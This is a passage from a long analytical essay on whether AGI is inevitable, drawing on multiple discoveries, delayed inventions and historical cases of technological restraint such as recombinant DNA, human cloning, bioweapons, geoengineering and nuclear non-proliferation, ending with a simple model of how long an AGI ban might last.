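Most modern multiples involve people who had read much the same books and journals, so the multiples are good evidence of what one scientific community will find next, but not of what every society must find. Clancy describes how research diverged when scientists lost touch with each other. During the First World War, scientists on opposing sides had great difficulty getting each other's journals, and the subjects of their papers grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. Persi Diaconis of Harvard was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it before he learned that Soviet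 mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

The Americas were cut off for far longer. Barnett and colleagues point out that people there independently developed writing, metalworking and the concept of zero. Shared journals can't explain that, so it is the best evidence that people with similar problems find similar solutions. But it concerns fairly early technologies, and the timing was very different from the Old World's. In a reply to the Mechanize essay, Ilija Lichkovski objects that when the Spanish and the Aztecs met, the Spanish had a seafaring empire and the Aztecs had nothing comparable.

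### Inventions that came late

Long delays are evidence against the claim that inventions arrive soon after they become possible. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who has built a "historical tech tree" of more than 1,550 technologies and the connections between them, describes a very long delay in the magazine Asterisk. The hourglass is a simple device that works much like a water clock, which the Egyptians had at least 3,500 years ago, and it requires blown glass, which people in the Middle East were making 2,000 years ago. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Europeans had already been building mechanical clocks for several decades, so the simpler device came after the more complicated one.

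The Aztecs used wheels on toys but not on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no oxen or horses to pull carts, but this doesn't explain why they had no handcarts or wheelbarrows. Ogburn thought that people had probably invented the wheel in only one place, and he admitted that rolling logs and tame animals weren't enough to explain its invention. He suggested that it might also have required certain cutting tools, metals, suitable ground and an urgent need.

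With such a long list of preconditions, a believer in a fixed order can explain any delay, perhaps correctly, by naming one that was missing. But if the preconditions include people wanting the invention enough to build it, we learn very little from the claim that inventions follow their preconditions. Whether people will keep wanting AGI enough to build it is a large part of the dispute.

The length of a delay also depends on which dates one chooses. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, American companies reinvented it in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays in 1968. Fortier-Dubois usually chooses the first practical version, which is sensible, but he admits that it can be hard to identify.

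### Whether small events change the destination

Lichkovski's main objection to the Mechanize founders is that a few people and events have outsized effects. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer, received a warning that five American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war. Lichkovski argues that as many such moments accumulate across many societies and technologies, their histories should diverge.

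Defenders of a fixed order can answer that these moments affect when and how a technology develops more than where it ends up. Merton argued similarly that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, so without that person, several others would still make the same discoveries. Lichkovski's own example of movable type partly supports this. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters, so it changed China much less than it later changed Europe. That enormous difference lasted for centuries, but both regions eventually had cheap printing.

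That answer is fairly convincing for inventions that many people want, but it doesn't cover Petrov's case, since a nuclear war could have stopped AI research for a very long time. Even if the answer is right, the timing and details of an invention can still vary, which matters a great deal for AGI. If AGI came 20 years later, safety researchers would have 20 more years to prepare, and who builds it and how may determine whether it is safe.

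### GPT-4 and the chips made for video games

Barnett and colleagues also apply the fixed-order argument to AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train a model as capable as GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This delay is much shorter than the hourglass's, which suggests that AI companies use new computing power almost as soon as they can get it, but it doesn't show that so much computing power had to exist by 2020.

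In a 2020 essay, "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker explained why inventions might not arrive in a fixed order. She argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her most important example is neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Researchers had worked out key methods for training them by the end of the 1980s, but training requires a vast number of simple calculations that a computer can do at the same time, and ordinary processors were badly suited to this. Graphics chips, which companies had developed largely to draw video games, suited it very well. In 2012 a team in Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a network that beat its rivals by a wide margin at recognising images.

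If fewer people had wanted realistic games, deep learning might have arrived many years later, or researchers might have pursued a different approach. Such odd ancestries are common in Fortier-Dubois's tree. He traces the computer partly to the French silk industry, where weavers used punched cards to control the patterns on their looms.

Ogburn's answer to this kind of example was that different histories can lead to the same invention. Pottery may have developed from basketry in Arizona, but it could have developed differently elsewhere. Weather forecasters and weapons laboratories also wanted computers that could do many calculations at once, so somebody would probably have built suitable chips eventually. This reply supports the claim that an invention will eventually arrive, but it allows the path to vary. The Mechanize founders make a stronger claim, that humanity will develop its technologies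 in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way.

### Two cases from 2026

A mathematical result OpenAI announced in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish that a discovery was made independently more than once. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any ties to other research. Washenko (2026), in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, calls the credit murky.

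Two groups found the method independently if OpenAI is right, but one followed the other if Buckmaster is right. Even a rumour can matter, because a researcher who hears that a method is working knows where to look. Independence is also in dispute for the telephone, the most famous multiple invention. In 1886 the patent examiner swore that he had shown Bell the papers Elisha Gray had filed, a few months after swearing the opposite.

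In the other case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while separately testing unreleased models, they had each discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The flaws had always been there to find. Outsiders can't tell whether this was a multiple, meaning the same discovery made independently, because the companies don't say whether they found the same flaws and are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

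The companies nevertheless draw a conclusion about inevitability, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two findings somewhat support this, at least for adversaries with equally capable models. They are much weaker evidence about anyone else, because Anthropic and OpenAI build similar systems and train them on much of the same published mathematics.

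### Which claims about AGI multiples support

Multiples, which are inventions made independently by more than one person, are most useful as evidence that AGI doesn't depend on any one builder. If Hall had lost interest in aluminium, Héroult would still have found the process. Multiples also reasonably support the claim that someone will eventually build AGI if research continues, because valuable goals that many people can see in advance tend to attract several discoverers. That claim assumes AGI is possible, which the history of other inventions can't establish. That history also can't show that AGI will come soon, since the hourglass took some 1,300 years and the timing of deep learning depended partly on graphics chips developed for video games.

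Multiples (inventions made independently by more than one person), such as the telephone, are no evidence that a ban on AGI would fail, and Merton's account suggests that a ban could work for a while. He said that nobody knew how many researchers a problem needs before its solution becomes likely, and that if their number fell far enough, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He was warning science funders against supporting too few researchers on the same problem, but governments that wanted to delay AGI could deliberately reduce the number of people working on it.

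## Technologies that were banned, abandoned or delayed

Scientists and governments have held back several technologies that other people wanted, with mixed results. Aguirre says humanity has already set limits on weapons of mass destruction and the bioengineering of humans. Both examples are weaker than they sound, because the Soviet Union built a huge biological arsenal after signing a treaty against it, and a Chinese scientist produced gene-edited children. But human cloning, which well-informed people called inevitable in the 1990s, still hasn't happened.

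### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, refused or abandoned a technology, though he says many need much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of the stranger ones. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then abandoned the project.

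Some technologies in the collection were delayed for reasons other than restraint. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after 5,000 years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it earlier. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The group has examined three cases: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

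Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks this happened because regulators are blamed when something they approve goes badly, but get little credit when it goes well and no blame for refusing something good.

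Restraint can end in at least four ways:

- **Forgone:** nobody has the technology.
- **Delayed:** people developed it later, or are now starting to.
- **Moved elsewhere:** one country stopped and others carried on.
- **Secretly continued:** somebody promised to stop, or appeared to, and didn't.

### Recombinant DNA and mirror life

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he put the experiment off.

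In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists respected it.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, then began relaxing them within a few years because the feared accidents hadn't happened. By 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly was selling insulin made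 by engineered bacteria, and the technique is now routine.

Berg's group had asked for a delay to assess the danger, and got one. The case is good evidence that competing scientists can quickly stop together when only a few laboratories can do the work. It offers little evidence on whether they would have stopped permanently, since they never intended to.

Giving up mirror life would be a bigger sacrifice. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can make some mirror versions, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A bacterium made wholly of mirror molecules might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it.

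In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror cell. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one herself but had stopped. According to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, the international scientific community took up the question. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists have since been pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

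*"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone agrees with that view, but it finds that preventing mirror life is harder than it looks. Scientists have to decide where to draw the line, because a mirror protein is harmless by itself but each new mirror component brings a whole mirror cell closer. Their restraint is also only two years old and hasn't been seriously tested. So far they have only held back from something they can't yet build, though *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says they might be able to build it in 10 to 30 years.

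### Cloned and edited babies

After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, and many other governments took similar steps. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* collects statements about cloning from Wired magazine over the next few years. The physicist Richard Seed, who wanted to clone a human, said in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001, a cover story predicted that somebody would clone a human within 12 months. The president of a cloning company told the magazine he had no doubt that human cloning was already happening, because it was "too bloody easy".

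A quarter-century later, nobody has produced evidence of a cloned person. Karpf argues that this is because science doesn't depend on lone geniuses. Cloning Dolly took 277 attempts, and a university team that tried the same with humans would have had to deceive its ethics board for years, knowing that getting caught would end every member's career.

That is a good answer to the idea of a rogue scientist, but it leaves out how difficult the biology was. No one reported cloning a primate by the method used for Dolly until 2018, when Chinese researchers announced two cloned monkeys. The people in Wired were therefore wrong about the science as well as the politics. Barnett and colleagues say human cloning became technologically feasible only about a generation ago, but the monkeys suggest even that date may be too early.

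Demand for human cloning was also low, since a clone is a baby and not a copy of the adult. Ethics and law still seem to have made a difference. Companies now clone pet dogs and polo ponies for paying customers, but nobody openly offers to clone people.

Restraint on editing embryos has been less successful. At an international summit in 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had hidden the work from most of his colleagues. A third edited child was born later. The Chinese government charged him with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup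 Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

His punishment probably deterred others for a while, but by 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were openly considering edited babies (Undark, 2026). Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, said that until then people had been "burying our head in the sand" (Michigan Public, 2025). Harrington wants to prevent disease, and told Le Monde that editing could be among the century's most important health technologies if it proves safe (Piquard, 2026).

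Two of the three companies have closed. A news report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. But Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, quickly started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York in September 2026.

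Palmgren (2025), in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, describes the field as still far from ready for patients, and since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from even considering an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But the norm against making edited babies has weakened. The scientist who did it in secret in 2018 went to prison, while companies now advertise the same goal to investors.

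### Biological weapons and blinding lasers

President Nixon ended the American programme to build biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, forbids developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. It took effect in 1975 but gave nobody the power to inspect suspicious laboratories.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Korzekwa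 calls it the best example he can think of where a government secretly did something widely regarded as unethical.

This was a very serious failure, because a superpower broke the treaty for almost 20 years and other countries could not prove it. Yet destroying its own stockpile had not made the United States weaker. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that a ban would discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. Most countries now belong to the treaty, but it still has no inspectors. The US government continues to accuse Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, which Russia denies.

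The ban on blinding lasers has held much better. By the early 1990s, armies could build portable lasers that would permanently blind soldiers from a long way off. The US Army was developing one, and a Chinese company was offering another for sale in 1995. The International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned against these weapons, and in October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The US Army cancelled its weapon around the same time. More than 100 countries have joined the protocol, and in the 31 years since it was adopted, no army is known to have blinded enemy troops with such weapons on any scale.

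However, governments gave up very little. The protocol allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, guide bombs or destroy an enemy's sensors, and it does not prohibit accidental blinding. Armies also have many other ways to disable a soldier.

### Nuclear excavation and supersonic airliners

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions, such as digging canals and harbours and releasing natural gas trapped in rock. In 1962 a single explosion in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth, which showed that nuclear excavation was possible.

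Fallout was the main problem. Inupiat villagers and biologists opposed a plan to blast out a harbour in Alaska, and the commission shelved it. The test ban treaty of 1963 then prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders, which ruled out most canals. Underground explosions in New Mexico and Colorado released gas, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. The programme ended in 1977 after 27 tests.

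The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, some of them to put out burning gas wells, and stopped only in 1988. No country does this now. The companies that had wanted to use nuclear explosions to extract natural gas eventually got it by fracturing the rock with high-pressure water, so they lost little by waiting.

Work on supersonic airliners also continued abroad after the United States stopped. President Kennedy announced an American project in 1963, soon after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. Boeing won the contract, and the government promised to pay most of the development costs. But an aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom all along its path. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 booms in six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they couldn't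 learn to live with them. Congress cut off the money in 1971, largely because of the cost and the noise, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land.

Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but airlines flew only 14 of them. It burned a lot of fuel, and the American ban on supersonic flight over land kept it off routes across the United States. The Soviet version carried passengers for about seven months. Congress probably saved taxpayers a lot of money by ending funding for an American supersonic airliner, so this is a weak example of people giving up a technology they had strong reasons to want.

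The US ban on supersonic flight over land had lasted more than 50 years when President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it in June 2025. A few months earlier, a small test aircraft had broken the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground. No airline yet offers supersonic flights.

### Nuclear power

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident and finished doing so in 2023. France generates about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and exports some of it to Italy. China is building more reactors than any other country. In 2025 the Italian government approved a draft law that would allow nuclear plants again.

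The United States made nuclear power expensive without banning it. Korzekwa says safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, the cost per kilowatt fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, as usually happens with a new technology. It then rose much more steeply than in France. Because utilities built fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, so restricting the technology's use also slowed its development.

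Regulation was only one reason nuclear power stopped growing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the end of its growth largely to Chernobyl and cheap natural gas. A utility that can burn cheap gas has much less reason to fight for a reactor. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the countries that held back on nuclear power still lost between $1 billion and $10 billion and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year, because burning coal pollutes the air.

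### Solar geoengineering

Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet by putting particles high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight. Aircraft could do the same deliberately. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would have direct costs of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But the whole world would share those benefits, and a large country might gain only about $10 billion a year, which makes acting alone much less tempting.

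Scientists were once reluctant to write about solar geoengineering, and published only one or two papers a year until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, argued that the idea deserved study. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. AI Impacts found that researchers had tried to arrange two outdoor tests of particles in the stratosphere since 2010, and that neither took place.

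In SCoPEx, a solar geoengineering experiment, Harvard researchers wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon at an altitude of 20 kilometres and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they planned a first flight in Sweden to test the balloon without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

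Two kilograms of dust would have done no harm, but opponents worried about what the research would lead to. Katharine Ricke, a geoengineering researcher quoted in Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), called this anxiety about what experiments "will lead to next" very well founded. Korzekwa points out that opponents also object to experiments partly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but that supporters cannot show this without experiments.

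The restraint on geoengineering may not last. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, published by Geoengineering Monitor, a group that campaigns against the technology, reports a £57 million research fund from a British government agency and a $50 million one from the Simons Foundation. A private company, Stardust, is also developing geoengineering technology. One of its founders told Heatmap that he had concluded the world was "definitely not winning" against climate change. Another Heatmap article argues that some country will almost certainly use geoengineering, whatever scientists and activists think of it. However, Tennessee and Florida have banned it.

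### Forgone, delayed, moved or hidden

Several of these technologies fit more than one description:

| Technology | Restraint began | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Delayed by months or a few years |
| Mirror life | 2024 | Forgone so far, but not yet feasible |
| Human cloning | 1997 | Forgone |
| Heritable genome editing | 2015 | Secretly continued by one scientist, otherwise delayed |
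| Biological weapons | 1972 | Forgone by most countries, secretly continued by the Soviet Union |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | Forgone |
| Nuclear excavation | 1977 | Moved elsewhere until 1988, then forgone |
| Supersonic airliners | 1971 | Moved elsewhere until 2003, now in development again |
| Nuclear power in Italy | 1987 | Moved elsewhere, with a return under discussion |
| Stratospheric experiments | About 2012 | Delayed |

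The technologies that nearly everyone has gone without for decades would have brought their owners little benefit. When a technology was plainly useful, as with recombinant DNA and nuclear power, someone either kept working on it or soon resumed. This fits the Mechanize founders' claim that people can't permanently give up anything with large, quick and unique advantages. Solar geoengineering might be an exception if it remains unused, because nothing else would cool the planet as cheaply or as fast, but the temptation to use it will grow as the climate warms.

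But long delays are common, even for useful technologies. Italy has gone 36 years without a working nuclear power plant. None of these restraints needed a global police state, which Barnett and Belrose both feared a long ban on AI would require. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that regulating one industry hasn't stopped progress in all the others.

### Doubts about how the cases were chosen

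Maas thinks his list probably understates how often people hold back from pursuing a technology, because the weapons that governments rejected are less well known than the ones they built. Historians may also assume that a technology was rejected because it could never have worked, when the people who rejected it were worried about its risks.

But there is a bias in the other direction too. AI Impacts looks for cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and then picks a promising one to study. This is a sensible way to find out how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint works. To find that out, somebody would have to list every serious attempt to hold back a technology and count how many succeeded. The Mechanize founders' examples of failed restrictions, such as those on printing and encryption, have the same weakness, because the founders chose them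 to make the opposite point.

The proposed motives are often doubtful as well. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 20th century because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. A simpler explanation is that the batteries of the time were heavy and gave a short range, which also explains why drivers who wanted to tour chose petrol cars.

Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted to use these technologies. Faster trials would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more by selling their vaccines two months earlier. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which electricity companies can't charge for. A technology can therefore be worth trillions of dollars to the world without giving anyone a strong reason to push for it.

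A commenter on *We can prevent progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong with a similar list of cases, argued that stopping superintelligence would have massive economic costs and need fast global coordination, and that its dangers are harder to grasp than a nuclear fireball. The commenter could find no case on the list that had all of these difficulties.

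## How far the record of restraint applies to AGI

Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can accept that people gave up blinding lasers and cloning babies, and still doubt that they could give up AGI. Barnett and colleagues think past cases are a fair test only if the technology promised a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage and had no substitute. They think the right comparison is nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than any conventional bomb, and which "many countries" built despite international efforts to stop them.

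### Whether anything could refute the criterion

Nuclear weapons allow a test of this criterion, despite Drago's complaint that nobody could refute it, because people recorded beforehand how tempting they expected the bomb to be. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, quotes him in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Robichaud also cites a survey of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, which found that an overwhelming majority treated the spread of the bomb to more countries as inevitable. Nuclear weapons therefore met the criterion, judging by opinion at the time.

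Barnett and colleagues are less clear about who they think is unable to refuse. The history of nuclear weapons supports their claim if they mean that humanity can't prevent such a weapon from being built, but it comes close to refuting the claim if they mean that every country able to build one will.

### Kennedy's forecast and today's nine

In a debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). Five countries had the bomb when 1964 ended. Kennedy had already given later dates by then. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to the transcript of *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963.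 He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

A secret study that Kennedy had received a month earlier named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973. Of these, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built one, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states today, with about 12,187 warheads among them.

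Kennedy wasn't exactly wrong, because he had said "unless we are successful". He was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he signed a partial one later that year.

### Why Sweden and South Africa gave up the bomb

Sweden got a long way towards a bomb. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how officials designed the country's civilian nuclear programme so that it could also produce plutonium for weapons. Researchers planned for 100 small weapons to use against an invading army, and by 1958 scientists were confident they could build them. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, was in favour at first, but his party was split, so he kept postponing the decision. Opponents campaigned, and public support fell from 40 per cent in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965. The air force began to worry that bombs would use up the money for its new fighter. The United States sold cheap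 enriched uranium to countries that promised not to use it for weapons, which made the Swedish reactors best suited to producing plutonium look too expensive. In 1968 Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons.

South Africa is the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal and then voluntarily dismantled all of it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six finished weapons and a seventh unfinished one in February 1990. De Klerk says in Gulf News' *South Africa* that the weapons no longer made sense once Soviet communism had collapsed.

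Robichaud attributes the slow spread to four things:

- **Protection.** The United States promised to defend allies who went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' ambitions.
- **Controls on exports.** After India's test in 1974, the countries that sold nuclear equipment agreed on what they would sell only under inspection.
- **Sanctions and force.** Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Belfer Center notes that Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 to keep it from getting a bomb.
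- **A norm.** Most governments came to see nuclear weapons as something that a respectable country doesn't need.

Determinists can reply that Sweden had a substitute for its own bomb, because its military believed that the United States would defend it, though Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever promised to. The reply is fair, but it weakens the criterion, because much of the protection that replaced national bombs was a policy that governments had chosen. Drago makes a similar point about energy, where fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, until governments and investors paid to make renewable power competitive. If people can create a substitute on purpose, nobody can be sure in advance that a technology is irreplaceable.

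Dozens of countries could go without nuclear weapons partly because the United States kept its own and promised to use them in its allies' defense. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence that AGI could be confined to a few owners than that nobody would build it.

### What the record leaves out

South Africa also shows why Maas thinks the record undercounts cases of restraint. De Klerk told parliament about the weapons only in March 1993, three years after ordering their destruction. If he had kept quiet, historians might still be debating whether South Africa ever had them. A government that studied building a bomb and then lost interest leaves even less evidence.

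People who argue for restraint have the opposite bias because they collect successes, and their favourite example is nuclear weapons. Robichaud notes that almost every other invention of the 1940s, including the jet engine, radar and the computer, spread around the world. This isn't a list of failed bans, since it includes inventions such as the microwave oven that nobody negotiated a treaty against. Efforts to stop the bomb spreading to new countries also did much less to restrain the ones that already had it. When the Cold War ended, the two superpowers were still aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other.

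A full count of known attempts avoids both biases. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, finds that 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one, and 10 acquired weapons. So 14 stopped before launching a programme, but most of those that launched one got a bomb. That is discouraging for restraint on AGI, since the leading companies launched their programmes years ago.

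### AGI compared on five features

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Cloning and blinding lasers | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage to the owner | Very large, but only military | Small | Very large, military and commercial, if the owner can control it |
| Substitutes | A powerful ally | Many | Narrower AI, for some purposes |
| Visibility of the work | Fuel plants are hard to hide | Low | Data centres are visible, but their use is not |
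| Capable actors | A few dozen countries | Many | Few now, probably more as costs fall |
| Who is in danger | Mainly the enemy | The child or the enemy | Disputed |

Developing AGI offers a larger advantage than developing the bomb did, mostly because of money, and this makes restraint harder. A half-built bomb earns nothing, but AI companies sell the models they build on the way to AGI. Maas lists several things that helped people abandon technologies in the past, including a lack of profitable intermediate products, public aversion, and control by a single institution. He thinks all three are weaker or missing for AI.

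Substitutes for AGI are more promising. Drago suggests building powerful specialised systems, like those that predict the shapes of proteins, instead of a general one. These might provide much of AGI's medical benefits, but they would be less useful to a military that expects its enemy to have AGI.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes a country technically more able to build weapons, but also makes secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly. Experts had long feared that civilian reactors would spread nuclear weapons, and this fear helped prevent that outcome by leading governments to adopt the policies that had these effects. Commercial AI might not help inspectors in the same way, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

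The small number of builders is the strongest reason to think restraint could work, but it may not last. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is less "excludable" than nuclear technology, meaning it is harder to stop others from having it. This is plainly true of ordinary AI, but less obviously so of the most advanced systems, as long as training them takes a vast data centre.

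### Whether the danger falls on the builder

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. It would therefore give them no advantage and fail the Mechanize founders' criterion. A government that understood this would hold back even without inspections. There are milder precedents for a technology that could harm those who develop it. The biologists who paused their work on recombinant DNA in 1974 would have been among the first people exposed to their own bacteria. According to Jonter, Erlander told his foreign minister in 1961 that he now thought nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

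But people hold back from a danger only if they believe in it. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, and the taboo against using nuclear weapons grew out of that. AI developers still disagree enormously about the risk. Even a developer who takes it seriously may accept a 5 per cent chance of dying in return for immense wealth and a longer life, while also risking the lives of eight billion people who get no say. Smaller harms, such as hacked websites and lost jobs, fall mostly on people other than the developers.

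The danger to builders would therefore help restraint a great deal if it were obvious, but at present it isn't. A serious accident might make it obvious, provided it was survivable, since a fatal one would come too late to persuade anybody.

### How long a ban could last

Barnett and colleagues allow that AGI could be delayed, but how much that matters depends on how long the delay can last. Suppose every country able to build AGI agrees to a ban, and each year there is a chance *p* that somebody builds it anyway. If *p* stays the same, the probability that the ban lasts *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

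| Yearly chance of a breakout | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

Nobody knows how likely a ban on AGI would be to fail in a given year, but nuclear weapons suggest a range. Six more countries have built the bomb since Kennedy's press conference in 1963, or about one a decade, which is roughly a 10 per cent chance each year. Most of them had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since the treaty took effect in 1970, only North Korea has joined it, left and built a bomb, or just under 2 per cent a year. The lower figure understates the risk, because countries that badly wanted a bomb tended not to sign. If a ban on AGI left out a capable country, its yearly risk of failing would probably be closer to the higher figure.

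The yearly chance could also change. No new country has joined the nuclear powers since North Korea's first test in 2006, and 20 years without a new one would be fairly unlikely if the chance were still 10 per cent. But SIPRI reports that the treaty's last three review conferences ended without an agreed outcome, and Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) links to a survey in which a majority of South Koreans wanted nuclear weapons. For AI, cheaper computing would raise the chance of a breakout.

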